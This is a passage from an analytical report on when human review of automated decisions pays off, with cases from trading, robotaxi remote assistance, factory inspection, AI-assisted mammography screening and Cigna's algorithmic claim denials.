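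Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the losses began, staff tried to diagnose the problem while the system was still trading. They made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

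An automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unintended positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these grew evenly over 45 minutes, they increased by about $2.5 million a second. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. If it had, trading would have stopped in about a second. At that rate, a person who took five minutes to stop it would have left the firm with about $740 million of positions.

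The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under it. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, so Knight had to bear the losses on the others. The other traders had bought and sold in good faith, and many had probably made further trades that relied on the first ones. Cancelling all the trades would have made them bear the cost of Knight's mistake.

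### Remote driving and remote advice

A driverless car brakes and steers by itself, but a person elsewhere can help it over a mobile network. In remote driving, the person controls the car's movement. In remote advice, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car decides whether and how to follow that advice.

Network delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving. Video has to reach the person, who must then react and send a command back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The table shows how far a car would travel before a remote command arrived, counting the delay in both directions and the 231 milliseconds that people took to press a button in the reaction test.

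| Speed | Person at a US centre | Person abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 7.1 metres | 9.8 metres |
| 10 mph | 2.4 metres | 3.3 metres |
| 2 mph | 0.5 metres | 0.7 metres |

These distances don't include time for judgement, so real ones would be longer. They help explain why companies that let remote staff move vehicles keep the speed low. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that remote staff can't drive Aurora's trucks. In the same collection of letters, Tesla says it permits remote driving at up to 10 mph, as a last resort for a car in a bad position. Waymo says it has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but that it had never used the tool outside training.

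A fraction of a second matters less when a remote agent only gives advice, because the car keeps control. If an agent takes five seconds to look at the scene and answer, cutting the network delay by 100 milliseconds shortens the wait by only about 2%. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats delay as a more serious concern. It found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard for how much is acceptable. An agent may answer based on a scene that has since changed, such as a gap that a cyclist has just entered. The companies reply that the car checks every suggestion against its own sensors, but that check only helps if the sensors can detect the cyclist.

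A vehicle's behaviour while it waits for a remote agent depends on the company and the situation. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions, and in the vast majority of cases they resolve the question before an agent replies. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of cars in service if necessary, which limits the queue of requests.

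Remote staff are also useful after an emergency they couldn't have prevented. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote agent in Michigan then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### How many cars one person supports

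In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. That ratio overstates how many moving cars each agent supports, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The 70 agents include senior staff who deal with collisions and the police, and not every agent is trained to answer every type of request.

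Workload per hour is a more informative measure. Seventy people on duty at all times work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week, so each hour of remote work supported about 34 rides and 340 miles. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote help costs about $0.88 a ride. A taxi driver who earns the same wage and completes three rides an hour costs $10 a ride. The saving disappears if each car needs a person watching it continuously, so the business depends on cars needing help only occasionally.

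According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot calculate how heavily those staff are used. Waymo gave its average response time only as "a matter of seconds". The February ratio is also out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October.

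### Answers that came late

A car's safe stop can become a hazard when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The requests came in a spike, and a backlog formed. Five or six people could have handled a 30-second check at every crossing if the checks had been spread evenly over 11 hours.

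In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo vehicles driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers.

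The remaining stops were still serious. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because too many cars needed help at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service sooner.

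A team large enough for a citywide blackout would be idle on almost all other days. Waymo changed the referral rule instead. A surge in questions about dark traffic signals now triggers an alert, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. This gives the cars more authority when people are overloaded. The change is sensible if the cars judge dark intersections well, but the 7,000 crossings are incomplete evidence of that because agents had confirmed some of them.

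### An answer that was wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this as a preliminary finding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo.

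The car was right to stop, but the human check replaced that decision with a wrong one. The break-even rule accounts for errors that human checks introduce.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the incident to dispute the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This criticism is fair, since a car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but can't reliably reject a wrong answer when it requested help because its own assessment was uncertain. The office also asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence was to blame. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the longer delay to Waymo's overseas centres can't explain the mistake.

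More time or a second opinion might have helped, and an empty car could easily have waited a few more seconds for either. Suppose an agent wrongly clears a car to pass a school bus in 2% of such cases. If the car moved only when two agents agreed, and their mistakes were independent, the rate would fall to 0.04%. The same rule would be much harder to apply during a blackout, when every extra answer lengthens the queue.

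Better agents wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the school district had reported that several other Waymo vehicles had passed stopped buses since the start of the school year. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, a month before the Austin incident.

### Refunds, loss limits and safe stops

The three industries use people differently because different things limit the harm from a wrong decision.

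| Decision | What limits the harm | When it has to work | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | A refund | Days or weeks later | The shop's lost goods |
| Stock order | A loss limit | Before the next order | Losses on trades already made |
| Driverless car | A safe stop | Before a collision | An injury, or a delay to an ambulance |

Card companies can let software approve nearly every payment because staff can refund mistakes later. If a bank takes a week to return $80, the cardholder is inconvenienced but usually has no lasting loss, so staff can work through disputes at an ordinary pace. Instant payments have the same speed and volume but weaker refund protection, so they need either better software or a hold on suspicious transfers.

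A loss limit has to stop trading automatically, because the loss keeps growing while a person thinks. People choose the limit, which takes judgement because one that is too high permits a ruinous loss and one that is too low blocks good trades on the busiest days. They also decide when to restart trading, and can take as long as they need.

A person has seconds or minutes to help a driverless car only after it has handled the immediate danger by itself and stopped safely. How long the car can safely wait depends on where it stopped. An empty car beside a kerb can wait an hour, but one blocking a fire engine needs help immediately.

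Human review is even harder on freeways, where a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds and stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after repeated incursions into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Earlier restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May hadn't prevented these incursions. Like a trading limit, the ban removes a whole class of decisions from the software, so nobody has to judge each manoeuvre in real time. It applies until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

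## Factory inspection

A factory can usually have a person check a circuit board with a suspected fault before deciding what to do with it, because the board does no harm while it waits. On a typical electronics line, software inspects every board and an operator checks the ones it flags. This is selective review, but the software may refer a much larger share of cases than a platform could have people check. At one Siemens plant, it flagged 40% of boards, and nearly all of those were sound.

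### From the camera to the review station

Electronics factories print solder paste onto a bare board, place the components on it and melt the solder in an oven. The board then goes through automated optical inspection (AOI), where cameras photograph it and software checks the images. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) describes this inspection on a Siemens line in Bavaria. The software measures features such as a component's position, its angle and the size of a solder pad, and compares them with limits that an engineer has set. If every measurement is within its limits, the board moves to the next production step. Otherwise it goes to a station where an operator examines it.

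Other systems compare the picture with one of a faultless board, a long-standing method that is still common, according to *Defect-Intent Ambiguity Addressing for Training-Free Deterministic PCB Defect Localization*. Newer systems use a trained model that gives each part a defect score. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) propose a design in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* that sends a part to a person if its score is uncertain.

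If the camera takes several pictures of a part, the software also needs a rule for combining them. *Evaluation of different defect-inspection setups for injection molding parts* uses a rule that rejects a plastic part if at least K pictures each contain at least τ detected defects. With K = 2 and τ = 1, the software won't reject a sound part because of a reflection in a single picture, but it will also accept a part with a scratch that shows from only one angle.

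At the review station, the operator looks at the flagged spot and labels it good or bad. On the line described in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), a second person used a microscope and recorded either "false scrap", meaning no defect, or a fault beyond repair. Sound boards rejoin the line, while faulty ones go to a technician for new solder or a new component, or to scrap if the repair isn't worth doing.

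Nobody at this station sees the boards that AOI passed. Electrical tests further down the line catch some of their faults. On one older line that I-Connect007 describes, only 75% of boards passed the electrical test the first time, even after the factory added a machine to inspect solder paste.

### Takt time

Takt time is the longest a station can spend on each unit if the line is to meet demand. It equals the available production time divided by the number of units required, so a line that must produce 320 boards in an eight-hour shift has a takt time of 90 seconds. The manufacturer in I-Connect007's account wanted a machine that could inspect every assembly in less than the takt time. TechnoLynx's *Automated Optical Inspection for PCB* warns that slowing the inspection decision is unacceptable because the whole line waits for it.

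At 3,000 boards a shift, the line must finish a board every 9.6 seconds (the takt time). If each check took a minute, the factory would need at least seven people working in parallel to check every board on the line. When the factory diverts only the flagged boards, the others keep moving and the operator's speed no longer limits the line.

A faster check can still matter where people inspect every unit. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a kitchen hood assembly line where a robot arm with a camera cut the quality check from 82 seconds per unit to 61. One station can now check 59 hoods an hour instead of 44. At a takt time of 70 seconds, the old check would have required a second station.

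Diverting boards works only if the operators keep up on average. One reviewer who spends a minute on each board clears 480 in a shift, so if 1,200 arrive, the rack gains 720 boards. According to I-Connect007, a large European maker of car electronics had a worse version of this problem. Its AOI machines flagged so many defects that an operator had to step in after every inspection cycle, and inspection became the line's bottleneck. The company moved its 20 or more machines off the line into separate work cells with their own staff.

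### Why the labour is affordable

A one-minute check at $30 an hour costs $0.50, more than three times the $0.15 assumed earlier for a social media post. Factories can afford it partly because their machinery limits how many boards they can make. The fastest line in I-Connect007's account placed 60,000 components an hour. If each board had 128 components, as on the line with the microscope, that would be about 470 boards an hour, or 3,750 a shift. Uploads to a platform can double without the platform buying or deciding anything, but a factory has to buy a second line to double its output, and another reviewer's wages are a small part of that decision.

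The boards can also wait in a rack, where the cost of delay in the break-even rule is close to zero, so reviewers can be busy nearly all the time without much harm. Delay matters more when the process itself is faulty. If a misaligned machine is spoiling boards and the first bad one sits in the rack for four hours, the line makes another 1,500 boards before anyone notices.

The value of the board also matters. At the Siemens plant, only one flagged board in 40 had a real defect. Without a human check, the factory could either scrap every flagged board, destroying 39 sound boards for each defective one, or release them all. Checking 40 boards costs $20. If operators catch 80% of the defects, each defect caught costs $25, far less than a failure in a customer's heating system would cost.

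Some boards justify far more than a minute of a person's time. AI servers use large, expensive chips that are hard to replace once mounted, and I-Connect007's *OKI Launches EMS for AI Server Equipment* reports that this has raised the cost of discarding defective products. At OKI, a Japanese electronics manufacturer, skilled technicians repair such boards partly by hand, including boards whose chips have more than 10,000 pins.

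A missed defect is most expensive when it leads to a recall. If 10,000 boilers have a faulty solder joint and each costs $100 to fix at the customer's home, the recall costs $1 million, as much as two million one-minute checks at 50 cents each.

### False alarms and the number of reviewers

Pfab and colleagues published data on all 440,274 solder spots that AOI flagged on the Bavarian line over 132 days. Operators judged 435,652 of them sound and 4,622 defective, so about 99% of the flags were false alarms. Siemens' case study of its plant in Rastatt, *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield*, reports that 97.5% of flagged boards were false alarms. A vendor's article in Evertiq gives a range of 30% to 80% across the vendor's customers, depending on how engineers program the machine.

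These percentages describe only the flagged items, so they don't show how much review work a line creates. That workload depends on how many items the software flags and how long each takes to review. Enao Vision, an AI inspection vendor, estimates that reviewing one false alarm takes 30 to 90 seconds. The table is based on 60 seconds per review and reviewers who are busy 80% of the time.

| Line | Items to review per shift | Hours of review | Reviewers on duty |
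|---|---|---|---|
| Enao Vision's example, 1.8% of boards falsely flagged | 54 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rastatt's rate before an AI filter, 40% flagged | 1,200 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Rastatt's rate with the filter, about 15% flagged | 444 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Bavarian line, counting each flagged spot | 1,112 | 18.5 | 2.9 |

The first three rows use Enao Vision's volume of 3,000 boards a shift, because Siemens doesn't give a figure for Rastatt. The last row assumes three shifts a day. Its estimate is probably too high, because an operator already holding a board can judge several spots on it quickly. At ten seconds a spot, half a person would be enough.

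Even 3.1 reviewers cost only $750 a shift, or 25 cents a board. A factory would like to save that money, but it can afford the reviewers.

### What AI filters do to the workload

The filter at Rastatt is a second piece of software between AOI and the operator. It learns from operators' past verdicts which flags are likely to be false, and releases the boards with those flags. Siemens reports that it raised the share of boards that pass without a human check "by 42 percent". This must mean a rise from 60% to about 85%, since adding 42 percentage points would exceed 100%. Operators therefore had about 63% fewer boards to check. The software paid for itself in eight months.

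Other companies report similar savings. ASRock Industrial's *Transforming Semiconductor IC Substrate Inspection with AI* claims a 50% to 70% cut in manual re-inspection of chip substrates. Circuits Assembly (2026) reports that OKI's new system reduces manual checking of large boards for AI servers by about 80%. OKI planned to introduce the system on customers' lines from July 2026. All three companies sell the technology or a service that uses it, and none of these accounts gives the share of real defects that the filter releases by mistake.

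That share determines whether the saving is real. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that aggressive filtering of false alarms can suppress genuine defects. Two Siemens researchers, Pfab and Rothering, measured how serious this problem can be in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025). They trained filters on the first half of the Bavarian records, aiming to remove at least 40% of the false alarms while missing no more than 1% of the real defects.

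Two of their models met both targets on average when tested on a random sample. On the later half of the records, the models still removed 40% to 78% of the false alarms, but they let 5% to 15% of the defects through. Production had changed, and the random sample did not show this because it came from the same weeks as the training data.

Accuracy alone would also have hidden the problem. A dummy model that labeled every flag a false alarm was right 99.2% of the time, more often than most of the trained models, but it released every defective board.

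The better of the two models removed about 60% of the false alarms in the later records but let through 8% of the defects. The Bavarian line averaged about 3,300 false alarms and 35 real defects a day, so this filter would avoid nearly 2,000 checks a day and let through about three defects. At $0.50 a check, that saves about $990 a day, so the filter is worth using only if a missed defect costs less than about $355. If a check takes ten seconds, the limit drops to about $59. A cheap board that still has to pass an electrical test might meet that condition, but a board full of AI chips wouldn't.

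Siemens continually updates the models it uses at Rastatt, while Pfab and Rothering trained theirs once, so the Rastatt filter may well stay accurate for longer. But updating requires new verdicts from operators, who no longer check the boards the filter releases. Pfab and Rothering suggest auditing a sample of the released boards. With this model, only about one released spot in 700 would be defective, so an operator who checked 200 released spots a day would find a defect about twice a week.

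General-purpose models might eventually save factories from having to train a filter for each line. *UniPCB* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing models that handle both text and images did poorly on circuit boards, and that one trained specifically on boards did better. Those tests date from January, and newer general models may now match the specialized one.

### How accurate human inspectors are

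See, Drury and colleagues write in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that engineers often design inspections on the assumption that people will do them perfectly. Long-standing evidence contradicts this assumption. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, reviewed research on inspectors since the 1950s in *Visual inspection* (2012). Judi See's summary of that review, in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), reports that error rates are commonly 20% to 30%, that inspectors miss defects more often than they reject sound parts, and that some inspectors miss even the most obvious defects.

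Sandia then ran its own experiment, in which 82 working inspectors from nuclear weapons sites examined small foil tabs used in detonation-critical components. Judi See reports in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* that they rejected 85% of the defective tabs, only slightly above an industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones.

At those rates, checking the $400 machined part described earlier, where 2% of parts are bad and scrapping a sound one costs $120, would lose money. The inspector would save $6.80 a part by catching defects but lose about $41 a part by scrapping good ones. The check would pay off only if a missed defect cost more than about $2,450. A missed defect in a nuclear weapon would easily cost more than that, so these inspectors may have been right to reject anything doubtful. Most factories would need a second person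 to re-examine the rejected parts, as on the line with the microscope.

The experiment also tested a form of selective review, in which inspectors rated their confidence in each decision and a second inspector re-examined the tabs with low or medium ratings. The full results showed that this was neither effective nor efficient, although See's first impression was that it might improve accuracy. Like the classifiers described earlier, inspectors can be confident in decisions that are wrong.

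If operators at the Bavarian review station missed 20% of defective spots, they released about nine a day in addition to the 35 they caught. Tobias Morlock, who runs process technology at Rastatt, thinks the constant false alarms make this worse by tiring operators, who then become more likely to approve a faulty board. Research on rare targets is consistent with his view. Rožanec and colleagues also found that people labelled product images less accurately as a session went on, and suggest using artificial images as seeded test errors.

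Operators' mistakes also affect the AI. Each of the Bavarian verdicts came from a single operator, and Pfab and colleagues don't know how many are wrong. A filter trained on these verdicts learns to release some of the defects that operators released, and the test can't detect this because it treats the operators' verdicts as correct. Some of the items counted as defects that Pfab and Rothering's filters let through may also have been sound.

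In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot system assembled motors in a working factory, but people still had to inspect its output periodically. The system detected only 78% of its soldering failures, about as well as an average human inspector. If 1% of motors had such a failure, it would miss 22 faulty motors in every 10,000.

People are much less useful as inspectors once defects become extremely rare. See and colleagues note that some production systems achieve about one defect in a million, and that inspection by eye is ineffective at that rate. A person who checked a board a minute would see about one defect in eight years of full-time shifts. These factories instead track measurements of the process, such as the amount of solder on each joint, and look for a shift in the average before it produces bad parts.

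### Bolts, carpets and aircraft parts

Some factories resemble a social network more than an electronics line because they produce too many low-value items for people to check each one. Suppose a machine makes 20,000 bolts an hour, each worth five cents, which leaves less than a fifth of a second per bolt. If each inspection took ten seconds, the factory would need 56 inspectors to keep up. A camera has to judge the bolts instead, and a puff of air removes the bad ones.

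Nobody re-examines the rejected bolts either; the factory melts them down. Checking a bolt takes ten seconds of labour, which costs more than the eight cents a sound bolt is worth, so the factory would lose money on checks even if every reject were sound. The same reasoning applies to bottles and tablets, where a false alarm costs a few cents and the line can't stop for a check.

Deming's rule is to inspect either all the parts or none, and cheap cameras make inspecting all of them affordable for more products. *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (2025) reports a system that inspects a component in about 0.3 seconds with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 1.2 seconds and 87.8% for an older method.

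People on such lines check samples to decide whether to accept or hold whole batches. An inspector might measure 200 bolts from a batch of 100,000 and hold the batch if any are bad. The sample will contain a bad bolt 98% of the time if 2% of the batch is defective, but only 18% of the time if 0.1% is defective. At ten seconds a bolt, inspecting the sample costs about $17, and the batch is worth $5,000.

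A cheap part can still cause expensive damage if it fails, such as a bolt that holds a car's steering column together. The manufacturer then needs a more accurate camera, or a record of which batch went into which car so that it can limit a recall. It is still impractical for a person to look at each bolt. Drug makers face the same problem with injections. European and US standards require them to inspect every filled container for particles, but allow a machine to do it.

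Carpet is made as a continuous sheet, so there are no separate units to divert. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) points out that an inspector beside a fast loom sees only a fraction of the surface, so more defects escape as the line speeds up. The factory it describes planned to raise output by 40%. If its inspectors saw half of the carpet before the increase, they would see about 36% after it. Cameras can cover the full width at any practical speed.

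Human inspection makes more sense for aircraft parts, medical devices and weapons. Many of these, like the turbine blade in the opening example, are worth far more than the labour of inspecting them. See and colleagues describe a US nuclear weapons plant where people inspect cables, critical components and even tools before each use. Small production runs are another reason to use people, because an automated system may need new equipment and training images for each product. Rožanec and colleagues confirm that no inspection system yet works for every product.

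A medical manufacturer that automates inspection has to prove afterwards how each decision was made. The system in *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) therefore uses fixed thresholds that staff can lock, and keeps logs for the device's official history. Storage adds to the cost. A plant with 500 cameras that each take one picture a minute over two shifts would need about 275 terabytes a month to store every picture, but only 27 gigabytes to store a numerical summary of each.

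Inspectors can miss faults even when they examine every unit. One common test for surface cracks uses a liquid that seeps into them and makes them visible. See and colleagues cite studies in which inspectors using this test found only about half of the defects. Aviation compensates partly by repeating inspections throughout a part's life. *Sample records for direct visual inspection* lists a 2012 US directive that required operators of one type of helicopter to inspect the rotor hub after 100 hours and then every 300 hours, at a cost of $85 per helicopter. If each inspection found half of the cracks, three inspections would find about 88%, provided the misses were independent and the cracks grew slowly enough to leave time for all three.

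## Medical images and insurance claims: where a person is required

In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read every scan in a breast screening programme. The second reading is meant to catch what the first one missed. Human review is practical here because women expect their results by letter, so a scan can wait days for a reader. Reading it takes perhaps a minute, and a missed cancer can be fatal. A named doctor is also responsible for the result, and a patient can sue if the doctor was careless.

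An insurer's doctor who refuses to pay for a blood test also signs the decision by name and has time to look at the case first. But a wrong refusal usually saves the health plan money, so the insurer has little financial reason to check. The amount of checking therefore depends on the law, the wording of the plan and the risk of a lawsuit.

### Two readers, or one reader and software

European guidelines recommend double reading of mammograms, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few breast radiologists. Readers review hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists must read each scan, and a consensus conference may follow.

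If a reading takes one minute and a radiologist costs $180 an hour, two readings cost $6 per woman. A programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women then spends $1,200 on readings per cancer found. That is cheap for what it achieves, so the shortage of radiologists is a more pressing reason to automate than the cost.

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

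*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. Every 100 scans therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a similar figure for the whole trial, a 44.2% reduction in workload.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's latest results. The results on cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis.

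| Result | Two readers, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that appears before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's main aim was to show that AI didn't raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that aim. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes an 18% increase, although ecancer announced the result as a 12% reduction.

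With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Data from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

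The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from sorting the scans and how much from marking suspicious areas. In the Nottingham experiment described earlier, readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. MASAI's readers may have done the same, but if so, the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

Routine screening has produced similar results. After Denmark's national programme began using AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 and readers' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the groups of women or their doctors may explain part of the gain.

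If each reading cost $3, MASAI's lower workload would save about $2.65 per woman, so a programme would save money on reading if the software cost less than that per scan. If the software cost $5 a scan, the programme would spend $2.35 more per woman, or about $1,700 for each extra cancer found, not counting follow-up tests and treatment.

### Clearing scans with no reader

Removing the remaining reader from the 90% of scans with lower scores would save nearly as much labour again. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.04. But two radiologists also read every scan in that trial, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Radiologists discussed the scans that the AI flagged before recalling any woman for tests.

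*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports, from Norwegian data, that the software version MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If nobody had read the lower-scoring scans, the programme would have missed 12.9% of these cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one.

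At MASAI's rate of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, the newer version would miss about 0.42 cancers per 1,000. Leaving 900 scans unread would save $2,700, or about $6,500 per missed cancer. The older version would save only about $3,300 per missed cancer. The single reader is worth paying for if finding one of these cancers at screening is worth more than the saving per missed cancer, and most people would say it is. But as the software improves, each cancer the reader finds among the low scores costs more. A programme could also clear only the scans with the very lowest scores, which would save less and miss fewer cancers.

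The same study also suggests that AI could catch some cancers that people miss. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of the scans from women whom human readers had cleared but who later developed an interval cancer. Some of these cancers may have been too faint for anyone to identify, but programmes should still count the cancers that human readers miss now when they assess the risk of AI missing some.

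Liability affects whether the hospital keeps the reader. Suppose 2% of the missed cancers lead to a successful claim averaging $500,000. Each missed cancer then costs the hospital $10,000 on average, more than the $6,500 it saves by dropping the reader, so it keeps the reader even if it ignores the harm to patients. If only 1% lead to a successful claim, the average cost falls to $5,000 and the hospital saves money by dropping the reader. Liability can therefore be relied on to keep the reader in place only if patients can discover and prove the mistake.

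US rules leave less to that calculation. Each mammography report must name the physician who interpreted the scan, so a facility can't clear a woman with software alone. EU law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for medical X-rays, including evaluating the results, but leaves open whether the practitioner must look at every image. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. That certification doesn't cover mammograms, and a hospital would still have to decide who is responsible for a missed abnormality.

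### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the US insurer Cigna uses to review claims for common tests and treatments. The software compares the code for the procedure with a list of diagnoses that justify it. Cigna pays if they match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who can sign a denial.

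According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor described signing off on 50 denials in ten seconds. Another doctor's name was on about 121,000 denials in that period, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

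The system's history shows how the cost of reviewing a claim can protect patients. Denying a claim used to involve a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. Many of the claims were no larger than that, so Cigna paid them. PxDx made denials almost free. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so the change would have lost money if each denial had cost $200 to review.

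Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for it. Cigna also says the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides summarised their cases for the court, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

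The lawsuit hasn't settled who is right. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument, holding that the plan's wording clearly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having a doctor just push the button. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would support a claim.

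The ruling was also a partial win for Cigna. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that three of the six plaintiffs left the case because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their claims. The remaining claims are that Cigna broke its duty to follow the plan's terms and violated California's unfair competition law.

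A fourth plaintiff withdrew in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, the two sides proposed a March 2027 deadline for written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

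### A signature and a check

Under PxDx, a doctor must approve each denial before it takes effect. Formally, this is per-decision review, at level 5 on the ten-level scale. But if the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctor is only signing off on the software's decision. To check a decision, a reviewer needs to see evidence that could change it, have time to consider that evidence, and be free to disagree.

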